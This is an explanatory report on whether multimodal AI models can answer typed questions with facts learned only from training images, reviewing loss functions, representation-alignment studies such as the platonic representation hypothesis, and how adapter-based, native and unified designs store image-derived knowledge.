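# Whether multimodal models can answer text questions with knowledge learned only from images

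## The question, and how images enter a model's training

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in, and sometimes produces, more than one kind of data, most often text together with images or video. Developers train it on all of these, but users often give it only text. Researchers call it cross-modal transfer when a model learns something from one kind of data and can use it when working with another. This report covers one case, in which a fact or procedure appears in the training images but nowhere in the training text, and someone later asks for it in a text-only query, meaning a typed question with no image.

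Suppose an invented town, Ostrel, has a flag with a white heron on a green field. The flag appears in the background of thousands of training photographs, and captions and street signs name the town, but no sentence in the training data describes the flag. The question is whether the trained model can answer "a heron" when someone types "What is on the flag of Ostrel?" without attaching an image.

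### Recall, reading and inference

A correct answer alone would not show that the model had used knowledge learned from images to answer a text question. The model may have recalled the fact, taken it from something in the prompt, or inferred it from related text, and an experiment has to distinguish between these possibilities.

Recall draws on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once people are using the model. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) calls this parametric memory and distinguishes it from contextual memory, which is whatever is currently in the input, and external memory, such as a database that the product consults. The typed question about Ostrel doesn't contain the answer, so with web search switched off, the model can get the heron only from its weights.

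Attaching a photograph of the town hall to the same question makes it a different task, because the model then only needs to describe what the photograph shows. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attached image can override what a model learned in training. The researchers gave two vision-language models (which take in images and text and write text) the words "The wolf is howling at the". Given only the text, both models continued with "moon", with probabilities of 78% and 100%. When the researchers added a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the probability of "moon" fell to 17% in one model and 0.02% in the other, and both switched to "sun".

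Even with an image attached, though, a model may have to answer from its weights, as it usually does when shown a painting and asked who painted it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, put a false statement about the artist into the prompt and counted how often models gave the stored answer anyway. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 4% of cases when the prompt named the painting and in 52% when the prompt showed it. One of their seven models, Gemma-3-27B, showed little difference between named and pictured subjects. A score on questions with pictures therefore reflects both what a model reads from the image and what it remembers, so it is a poor guide to what the same model could recall from a text-only question.

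Inference is harder to rule out. If the training text mentions that Ostrel's football club plays in green and is nicknamed "the Herons", a model could guess the flag without having processed any photographs. Language models can make much less obvious deductions. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 only on the distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No document identified any labelled place, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The model could still identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable, but it was stronger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and both models are now several generations old.

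This is why the careful experiments on images use invented facts. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, gave all their subjects fictional names, had a language model check the captions for hints, and roughly balanced the possible answers so that no one answer was a reliable guess. A model that guesses will still be right half the time on their questions about size and one time in six on those about colour, so only scores above those rates are evidence of transfer.

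### Tokens, loss and the vision encoder

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that really follows and computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gave the true token a high probability. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of open multimodal models, gives the loss for one token as

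$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the true token, $x_1$ to $x_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the next word is "heron" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. For the flag this has a blunt consequence: a detail in a photograph leaves a trace in the weights only if it affects some loss.

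Most multimodal models include a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a sequence of vectors. In the default set-up of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 vectors. A small connecting network usually converts these into a form the language model can process. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors go into the language model's input alongside the vectors that represent words. Some developers attach a ready-made encoder to a finished language model in this way, while others train a single network on text and images from the start.

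Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge general dataset. The Qwen3 language models were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage on narrower data. It is real training, as Lin stresses, and it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

Researchers tend to fine-tune a finished model because it is much cheaper than planting an invented flag in a pretraining run. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught the small open model Gemma-3-4b to name 100 invented people, using up to 100 different photographs of each. This training is far more concentrated than pretraining, where a flag might appear only in the background of scattered holiday pictures among trillions of tokens.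 A result from fine-tuning therefore may not hold for pretraining.

### Three routes from a picture to the weights

*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on a scientific PDF. A developer can convert each page to text beforehand, supply the page image as context while the model predicts text, or make the model predict the page image itself. The same options exist for any picture, and what the model can learn about Ostrel's flag depends heavily on which one the developer chooses.

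According to Zhang and colleagues, multimodal training usually uses the image as context. The image is given as input, and the loss is computed only on text. In the formula above, the earlier tokens may be image tokens, but $x_i$ is always text. Suppose a photograph of the market is followed by the caption "Saturday morning in Ostrel". No other town flies a heron on green, so the flag helps the model predict the word "Ostrel", and training will strengthen that connection.

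This example teaches the model about the flag only indirectly. The caption never contains the word "heron", so nothing in the example trains the model to produce that word in answer to a question about the flag. If a station sign in the same photograph spells out the town's name, the flag adds little to help the model predict that name. If the caption comes before the photograph and no text follows the photograph, the photograph has no effect on the loss.

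In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much images contribute on this route. They trained pairs of models from scratch on identical text, computing the loss on text tokens only. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding of the same length. On the text that accompanied images, the padded models' loss was 3.35% higher at the smallest computing budget tested and 8.09% higher at the largest. Most of the loss on web captions and articles still hardly depends on images, so what a model learns from them about any single flag can lower the loss only slightly.

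The caption example also trains the model to go from the flag to the town's name, whereas the typed question starts from the name and asks for the flag. Wen and colleagues trained in the same direction as the caption example, giving the model a photograph and a question and training it to predict the person's name. Their text-only test then gave a written description of the person and asked for the name. The equivalent for Ostrel would be "Which town's flag has a white heron on green?", which is easier than "What is on the flag of Ostrel?" because it runs in the same direction as the training. Even within text alone, language models are known to have difficulty with the reverse of a relationship in their training data, a problem called the "reversal curse". *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that can draw things they cannot describe, compares its findings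 with this problem.

The direction problem goes away when the model is trained to predict the image. The training example then begins with words, such as "the market square in Ostrel", and the loss measures how much the predicted picture differs from the real one. To accurately predict the patch of sky where the flag hangs, the network has to get from "Ostrel" to a white heron on green, so the loss directly trains the link from the name to the flag.

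Models are trained on images in different ways. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), researchers trained one network with the usual next-token loss for text and a second loss, flow matching, for images and video frames. Flow matching mixes a compressed version of the image with random noise and trains the network to predict the way back to the clean image. The developer weights the two losses and adds them together; the experiments in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* weight the image loss three times as heavily as the text loss. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their models to predict the visual features of the next patch of a document page, without a caption. The missing caption matters little for a page, which contains its own words. But an uncaptioned photograph of Ostrel would teach the model what the flag looks like without linking it to the town, unless the town's name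 was legible in the photograph.

Training a model to predict images does not train it to name what they show. The model learns to put a heron-shaped patch of white in the picture, but whether it can then write "heron" has to be tested. Li and colleagues built a test almost identical to the flag case. They paired the prompt "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey" with a picture of a jersey bearing the number 10, which appears in no caption, and later asked for the number in a typed question. Models may struggle with such questions, since Aerni and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 reproduced famous film posters far more accurately than it described them.

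Conversion to text happens before the model is trained. For Qwen3, the developers used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to recognise the text in a large volume of PDF-like documents, then cleaned the result with another language model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this produced trillions of tokens. Qwen3 is a series of language models, and a good deal of the text they learned from started out as images of pages.

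Whether the conversion to text preserves Ostrel's flag depends on the tool. Character recognition returns the lettering in a photograph, perhaps "OSTREL" and the name of a bakery, but drops the heron, so the flag gives no training signal. A captioning model might write "a green flag with a white heron above the market stalls". If the town's name stays attached, this gives the strongest signal of all, because the model has to predict the word that answers the question. But the fact then no longer appears only in pictures, and anyone who inspects the converted text can find it.

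### Why the answer matters, and what evidence bears on it

Developers can remove hazardous documents from a model's training text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. If images and video are not filtered too, the model may still learn hazardous information from them, and the protection then depends partly on whether a text question can elicit it. Aerni and colleagues warn that filtering only one kind of data could leave unsafe concepts in a model.

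No single kind of study settles the matter, and several of the best-known kinds address a neighbouring question.

- Comparisons of internal representations test whether vision networks and language networks arrange the same things in similar ways. Similarity would make transfer easier to explain, but it cannot show that any particular fact has crossed over.
- Work on model designs asks where a fact from a picture ends up, and whether a typed question ever reaches the weights that store it.
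- The most direct evidence comes from teaching a model invented facts through photographs or through image generation. Does a fact that no text contains come out in words, and how often compared with a test in the kind of data that taught it?
- Deletion experiments train a model to lose a fact in one kind of data and then test for it in the other. They bear on whether the model holds one shared record or two separate ones.
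- Before-and-after tests show whether visual training raises or lowers scores on typed questions in general. Tracing a gain to particular pictures is usually beyond them.
- Some benchmarks pose the same problem as typed text and as an image; *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) does this with whole paragraphs of information. These measure how well a model reads, and recall enters only indirectly.
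- Training on images of pages, screenshots and slides tests whether a model can learn what a document says from its picture, and how this compares with training on the extracted text.
- Studies of silent video ask whether a model can put a procedure into written steps when nobody narrates it, as with a cook who works without speaking. If the video is part of the prompt, that is reading again, and only a test without the video would show recall.

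## Comparing the internal representations of vision and language models

Each layer of a neural network turns a photograph or sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call a representation. Similar inputs tend to get vectors that are close together. A vision model may place a photograph of a heron near photographs of storks and far from photographs of ferries, and a language model may do something similar with their captions. If the two models' representations were arranged in similar ways, it would be easier to explain how knowledge learned from images could be used to answer text questions.

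### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training objective and type of training data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. Photographs and sentences are both shadows in this comparison, and the hypothesis is that large enough networks learn the same model of the world from either.

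"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures that would make networks' representations more alike. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution if one exists. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which would keep a very large network from settling on a needlessly complicated one of its own.

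Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument about an idealised world made of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and exactly one text, and either of them identifies the event. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. For the learners they consider, the similarity between two images $x_a$ and $x_b$, measured by the inner product of their vectors, ends up as

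$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The fraction compares how often $x_a$ appears near $x_b$ with how often $x_a$ appears overall, and $c$ is a constant. Because images and texts match one to one, the image of a heron appears near the image of a river exactly as often as the heron's text appears near the river's text. The formula therefore gives the same similarities for images and texts, apart from the constant.

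A caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so real captions and photographs do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues expect the information shared by an image and its caption to limit how closely the representations of vision and language models can align. In a preliminary check, alignment rose as captions became more detailed, which fits this expectation.

Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models turned the images into vectors, and language models did the same with the captions. The researchers compared which items lie near each other in each set, because they could not compare the vectors number by number. The networks have different numbers of dimensions, and the coordinates in one do not correspond to those in the other.

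### Scoring agreement by nearest neighbours

The mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour score works on a gallery of $n$ paired items, here images and their captions. For each item $i$, one finds the $k$ other items nearest to it in model A, written $N_k^A(i)$, and the $k$ nearest in model B, written $N_k^B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

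Take five captioned photographs and $k = 2$. The neighbours below are invented for illustration.

| Item | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | stork, rowing boat | stork, rowing boat | 2 of 2 |
| Stork | heron, lighthouse | heron, rowing boat | 1 of 2 |
| Rowing boat | heron, ferry | ferry, lighthouse | 1 of 2 |
| Ferry | rowing boat, lighthouse | rowing boat, lighthouse | 2 of 2 |
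| Lighthouse | stork, ferry | ferry, rowing boat | 1 of 2 |

The five shares are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the score is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. The score is high partly because each item has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would share half of their chosen neighbours by chance, on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$. This is 0.5 for the five photographs and about 0.01 for 1,024 pairs with the $k = 10$ that Huh and colleagues used.

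On the Wikipedia pairs, language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models. CLIP, a family of vision models trained on images paired with captions, scored highest. But alignment reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that of the ten photographs nearest to a given photograph, fewer than two on average had captions among the ten nearest to the given photograph's caption. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the representations.

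Some of the apparent convergence comes from how it is measured. Gröger and colleagues show that global measures, which use all distances at once, give wide networks higher scores even when the networks are unrelated. Deep networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, they shuffle the pairing of images and captions, see how high the score gets by chance, and rescale. After this correction, the trend toward agreement in global measures largely disappeared, but agreement on which items are neighbours remained. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

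Vision and language models may still converge globally, but the evidence is mixed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured global structure by comparing the links in each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the items. Agreement on these links also rose with model size after correction, though it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour score. It also found that the correction itself can reverse a trend. In three LLaMA models, the correlation between size and a global similarity score went from 0.68 to −0.85 once the best match over layers was corrected. At layers fixed in advance, the corrected score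 still rose with size in all four model families tested.

### What happens with more pictures

A thousand pictures is a very sparse sample of the visible world. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much larger gallery, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. As the gallery grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k = 10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k = 1$. Smaller experiments with video and audio in place of images showed the same decline.

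A denser gallery makes the test stricter because it contains closer matches. If a gallery of 1,024 pictures contains only one other car, both models will probably pick it as the nearest neighbour of a car, whatever features each relies on. In a gallery of millions, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model a caption that names the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they count as a disagreement. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, whereas ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%. When Koepke and colleagues increased $k$ with the gallery size so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable.

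Two language models of different sizes, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged galleries, so the formula alone doesn't explain the fall. The near-total loss of overlap in close neighbours is specific to comparisons between vision and language models.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many released since the original study, to see whether stronger models still agreed more with DINOv2. When strength was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, agreement levelled off among the newer models. The trend partly continued on two older measures that are closer to plain text prediction.

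Another problem is that any photograph has many correct descriptions and any short description fits many photographs. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each text. Scores fell as they added alternatives, even when they counted any caption or image from the right group as a match. They treat the drop mainly as a weakness of the score, since an image's nearest neighbour in a model's representation may now be another picture of the same thing.

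A different measure gives a more favourable result. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, used linear regression to predict one model's vectors from the other's. Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image improved the predictions, up to about ten captions, and averaging several images for one caption helped too. Shuffling the pairs removed the benefit. Turning the photographs grey had no significant effect, while removing the objects or the background made the match clearly worse, so the match depends on content rather than surface appearance. When two generated images illustrated the same text, the one people preferred also matched the text better, on average over 1,000 comparisons. This last result shows that the match reflects how well a picture fits its text, but not that the two models would pick the same close neighbours among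 millions.

Koepke and colleagues tested which structure vision and language models share by generating captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Agreement between vision–language pairs was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences between pictures, but only 51–58% on a measure of the whole ordering of distances. Longer captions improved agreement up to 100–250 words but no further, which suggests that missing detail in the captions is only part of the explanation. The division between coarse and fine structure is less clean than the paper's summary implies, because agreement on distances within a single category was 77–85% of the vision-model level. Still, the evidence for agreement is much better for kinds of things than for close distinctions, such as telling a particular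 town's flag from thousands of other flags with birds on them.

Shi and colleagues give the best reply in defense of the hypothesis. They point out that keeping $k$ fixed while enlarging the gallery tests agreement at a finer scale, so a low score there does not invalidate a higher score at a coarser one. On photographs from the COCO dataset, the median vision–language score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But when they raised $k$ from 10 to 100 and made the gallery ten times as large, the medians stayed within 4% of each other. Koepke and colleagues' own data support this reply. On a million pairs, stronger language models again agreed better with vision models once $k$ covered the nearest 1%.

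The reply supports the original measurement but doesn't establish that the models share one representation, because models that did would agree at every scale. Shi and colleagues say only that the collapse is "at least partly" an effect of scale, and they also found that vision–language scores fall faster with gallery size than scores between two vision models. The two groups largely accept the same facts but differ over how much agreement between models counts as convergence.

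### Internal directions that change the output

A vision model and a language model could arrange their internal vectors similarly but still use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) therefore compares how changes to these vectors affect a model's output. It uses the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word a direction in a chosen layer. Moving the layer's vector in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later in the text.

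The direction comes from two ingredients. Write $h_{\ell,p}$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $L$ for the last layer. The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the last layer at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts and positions. The vector $u_t$ is what the model uses at its output to score word $t$. Then

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p' \geq p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right], \qquad v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

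and $v_t$ is the direction that does most, to a first approximation, to promote word $t$.

Murphy and Brostow computed these directions in two models and looked for a single rotation that maps the first set onto the second. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it works only if the two sets have nearly the same shape. They fitted it on some words and tested it on others. Between language models from different developers, the rotation transferred 92% as much of the steering effect as the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew.

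In one experiment, they subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text. They rotated the result into the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, using a rotation fitted on 1,446 other words. Then they showed Qwen3-VL a photograph of a dog and added the rotated vector to the vectors that represent patches of the photograph. When asked what was in the picture, the model answered "elephant".

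The effect was confined to the part of the image where the vector was added. With two dog photographs side by side and the vector added to only one half, the model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests across 24 pairs of objects. Qwen3-VL's own vector for the same change worked in every test, while a rotation fitted on shuffled words worked in none. On whole images, the rotated vectors succeeded in 87% of tests. They were much less effective on grey or unrelated pictures, which suggests that they changed how the model processed the photograph rather than just making it output a particular word. After the change, the model's answers about other visible attributes also fitted the new object in 74% of tests, compared with 6% without it.

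Qwen3-VL, however, had learned from pictures paired with text, so its training had already connected the look of an elephant with the word. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used 19 image classifiers that had never processed text and had been trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Directions from the language models raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold in the classifiers, and directions from the classifiers also worked on the language models. But on the logarithmic scale Murphy and Brostow used, the transferred directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, so much of the transferred information was about the general kind of thing, such as a bird, and less was about the specific category, such as a heron.

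Vision models trained without categories did worse. DINOv2, which most of the nearest-neighbour tests used, showed no such agreement in its output directions, even though its representations of pictures partly match those of language models. Training on nameable categories seems to matter here, but a photograph with a flag in the background has no category label for the flag.

### Why similar arrangements arise

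Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer an explanation based on hidden structure in the data. They assume that a sentence and its translation are generated by the same tree of choices. The two languages share the upper levels, which hold the abstract content, but differ in the lower levels, which hold the vocabulary and surface grammar. A picture and its caption would be related in the same way.

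The researchers built artificial languages on this plan. Belief propagation is the best possible way to predict the next token in such a language. It infers the hidden choices level by level from the tokens so far, then works back down to the next token. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps in order, the first and last layers handle one language's surface rules, and the middle layers hold the shared content. Similarity should therefore peak in the middle layers and weaken as two languages share fewer levels.

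Small transformers trained on the artificial languages behaved this way, and so did pairs in which each transformer had learned only one of the languages. The open model OLMo-3-7B shows a similar peak for English and Polish sentences. Doshi and colleagues didn't test pictures, but He and colleagues had found that agreement between vision and language models is also strongest in the middle and later layers.

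Their theory distinguishes similarity from alignment. Two representations are similar if the same items are neighbours in both. They are aligned, in the stricter sense used by Doshi and colleagues, if they also store the shared content along the same directions, so that a readout (the part that turns a vector into an answer) trained on one works on the other without further training. Representations can be similar without being aligned, and in the artificial languages, alignment appeared only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Web pages that mix text and photographs might have the same effect in a multimodal model, though that is a guess by analogy.

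Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that, under certain assumptions, separate JEPAs trained on images and text learn representations that differ only by a rotation. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give two related inputs similar vectors while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out. The theorem assumes that every image and every text fully determines the scene it shows or describes, that training pairs up the same scenes in both kinds of data, and that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. The result follows because, under these assumptions, the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates.

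Balestriero and LeCun argue that ordinary language models match vision poorly because next-token prediction in effect pairs the start of a document with its continuation. These share wording and style as well as subject matter, and no photograph contains the wording. They instead trained a text model with 109 million parameters on texts attached to web images, pairing different texts about the same image. It scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. Language models' low scores are therefore partly due to how developers train them. However, the improvement is on the small, coarse gallery, so it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

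The measured gain from pairing texts about the same image still stands, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The theorem assumes that a caption fully determines the scene. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that it cannot, because a caption describes only part of an image. Even if both views in a training pair did identify their shared scene, any way of assigning spread-out vectors to scenes would give the two views the same vector and satisfy the objective perfectly. With many more scenes than dimensions, two networks could then both be optimal and have nothing in common.

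### From similar arrangements to a stated fact

All the nearest-neighbour results come from items that both models can process. The vision model gets a photograph, the language model gets a caption of it, and the score compares the photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision model with the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. No caption describes Ostrel's flag, and Huh and colleagues do not expect convergence in this situation, since two models with fundamentally different information cannot arrive at the same representation.

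Having a concept is also different from having learned a fact. Murphy and Brostow could carry "elephant" from one model to another with a rotation fitted on other words because both models had already learned about elephants. "Heron", "green" and "flag" would presumably carry over in the same way. The fact that Ostrel's flag has a heron on it links two concepts, and a model can have both concepts in the right places without having learned the link. A language model that has never processed an image has the concepts "heron" and "flag", but it has no way to determine what Ostrel's flag looks like.

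A multimodal model is in a better position because photographs of the flag have adjusted its weights. But information in a representation may still have little influence on the answer. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were very similar in the earlier stages of processing (0.875 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) and much less so in the later stages (0.274). A simple classifier trained on one model's internal vectors could predict whether another model would answer correctly, though only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from the vectors changed at most 5.5% of the answers. The models were text-only and the signal was weak, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't measure how facts learned from pictures affect answers.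 *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, raises the related concern that without an account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

Suppose two multimodal models have both learned the flag from photographs, but only one can answer the typed question. Their nearest-neighbour scores could still be almost identical. In a gallery of 1,024 pairs, the flag's row contributes less than a thousandth of the total. That row also compares only the flag's neighbours, so it does not measure whether a model can get from the name "Ostrel" to the word "heron".

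## Where image-derived knowledge is stored in different model designs

When a multimodal model receives a typed question with no image, its vision encoder and the small network connecting that encoder to the language model have nothing to process. What the model learned from photographs of Ostrel's flag can therefore affect its answer only if training put that knowledge into weights that also process text. How likely this is depends on the model's design and on which weights training changes.

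### The path of an image through three designs

An adapter-based model joins an already trained language model to a separately trained vision encoder. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) calls this the dominant recipe for multimodal models. The encoder is typically CLIP or the similar SigLIP, and a small network called the projector connects it to the language model.

*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes two training stages for LLaVA, a much-studied open model of this kind. The first stage changes only the projector's weights and leaves the encoder and the language model unchanged. The second stage trains both the projector and the language model on images with questions and answers. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes these two stages as typical of modern multimodal models.

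A natively multimodal model learns from text and images together from an early stage. Its parts may look the same as those of an adapter-based model, so researchers do not always agree on the label. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes Gemma 3's architecture as an adapter design because it has a ready-made vision encoder. But Gemma 3's language model processed images during pretraining, and *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) classes it as native. Training history matters more here than architecture because it determines which weights the images could change.

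Unified models also generate images. In the default set-up of *Beyond Language Modeling*, a frozen encoder turns each image into vectors, and a linear layer passes them to a transformer trained from scratch. Each transformer layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately and is thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. In this model, text and images share the attention but have separate feed-forward layers.

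| Design | Training stage | Vision encoder | Connecting network | Language model or transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter-based (LLaVA) | Fitting the projector | Frozen | Updated | Frozen |
| Adapter-based (LLaVA) | Questions and answers about images | Frozen | Updated | Updated |
| Natively multimodal | Pretraining on text and images | Frozen or updated, depending on the model | Updated | Updated |
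| Unified (*Beyond Language Modeling*) | Pretraining on text and images | Frozen | Updated | Updated by the text loss and the image loss |

Developers usually fine-tune native and unified models on questions and answers afterwards, which updates the transformer again.

### What training on images can change

Write $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector and $\theta$ for the language model's weights. If a user attaches an image $I$ to a question $x$, an adapter-based model gives an answer $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y \mid P(E(I)), x)$. For the typed question alone, the probability is

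$$p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and neither the encoder nor the projector appears in it. If developers train only those two parts, every typed question gets exactly the same answer probabilities as before the model processed its first image. The projector may have learned to convert the heron flag into something that the language model treats like the word "Ostrel", but a user can reach that knowledge only by supplying a picture.

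Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected small Qwen3 language models to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text or labels, and trained only the projector. The training questions were like "Is there a crow in this image?", and the researchers computed the loss only on the answer, "yes" or "no". In the strictest version, no training question mentioned a broader category such as "bird" or "animal". The models still did better than chance when asked whether new photographs of crows showed a bird. When the researchers replaced the language model's trained weights with random ones, performance on the broader categories was close to chance.

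The knowledge that a crow is a bird must have come from the language model's training text, since no other part of the system had been exposed to it. This is transfer from text to images. The flag question requires transfer from images to text, which the experiment could not have shown because the language model's weights never changed.

Xu and colleagues also trained models on deliberately wrong labels. Shuffling labels within a category, so that "crow" went with photographs of penguins, barely changed the results. But when they shuffled labels across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, recognition of the broader categories fell to about chance. The language model therefore needed pictures of birds to resemble one another, and was not simply applying a rule that crows are birds to whatever the projector labelled a crow.

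Once the language model's weights can change, as in LLaVA's second stage, images can leave a trace in them. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training shifts each weight, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i \mid I, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where the sum covers only text tokens, so training has little reason to store a flag that doesn't help to predict any of them. The photograph is also part of the input. A question about something visible in it rewards better reading, and a model that reads well can get a low loss without remembering anything about this particular photograph. The pressure to remember is greatest when the text adds something that the picture does not show, such as a person's name. But the link that training then strengthens runs from the picture to the name, as in the caption example earlier.

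### Sharing or splitting the layers

In a unified model, the image loss rewards storing what the flag looks like. Suppose the model has shared attention but separate feed-forward layers for text and images, and a training example is the phrase "the market square in Ostrel" followed by a photograph. The text layers could add information about the heron on the flag while processing "Ostrel", and attention could then carry it to the image positions. Alternatively, attention could carry only the town's identity, and the image layers could add the heron. Both solutions draw the flag equally well, so the image loss doesn't favour either. But a typed question never activates the image layers, so only the first solution could help answer it.

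No experiment has yet traced an individual fact through such a model, but researchers have tested the effects of sharing more or fewer weights between text and images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared models trained from scratch on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens with models trained on only one of the two. To make the effects easier to see, the researchers paired ordinary text with single-colour pictures, and ordinary photographs with a toy language in which each word is one letter repeated. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower values are better for both measures below.

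| Parts with separate copies for text and images | Text perplexity, compared with text alone | Image loss, compared with images alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |

Separating both the feed-forward layers and normalisation, which rescales the vectors, while keeping attention shared also gave smaller gains than separating the feed-forward layers alone. The researchers conclude that text and images compete for capacity in shared feed-forward layers, while shared attention and normalisation let each benefit from the other.

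The gain in text prediction can't come from facts learned from pictures, because a single-colour square contains no facts that the text lacks. With ordinary photographs, text perplexity was 0.075 worse than with text alone. The table therefore shows which designs make joint training easier, and gives little evidence about whether facts transfer. However, the design in the last row separates every part, so it is effectively two networks side by side, and almost nothing it learns from images can help answer a typed question.

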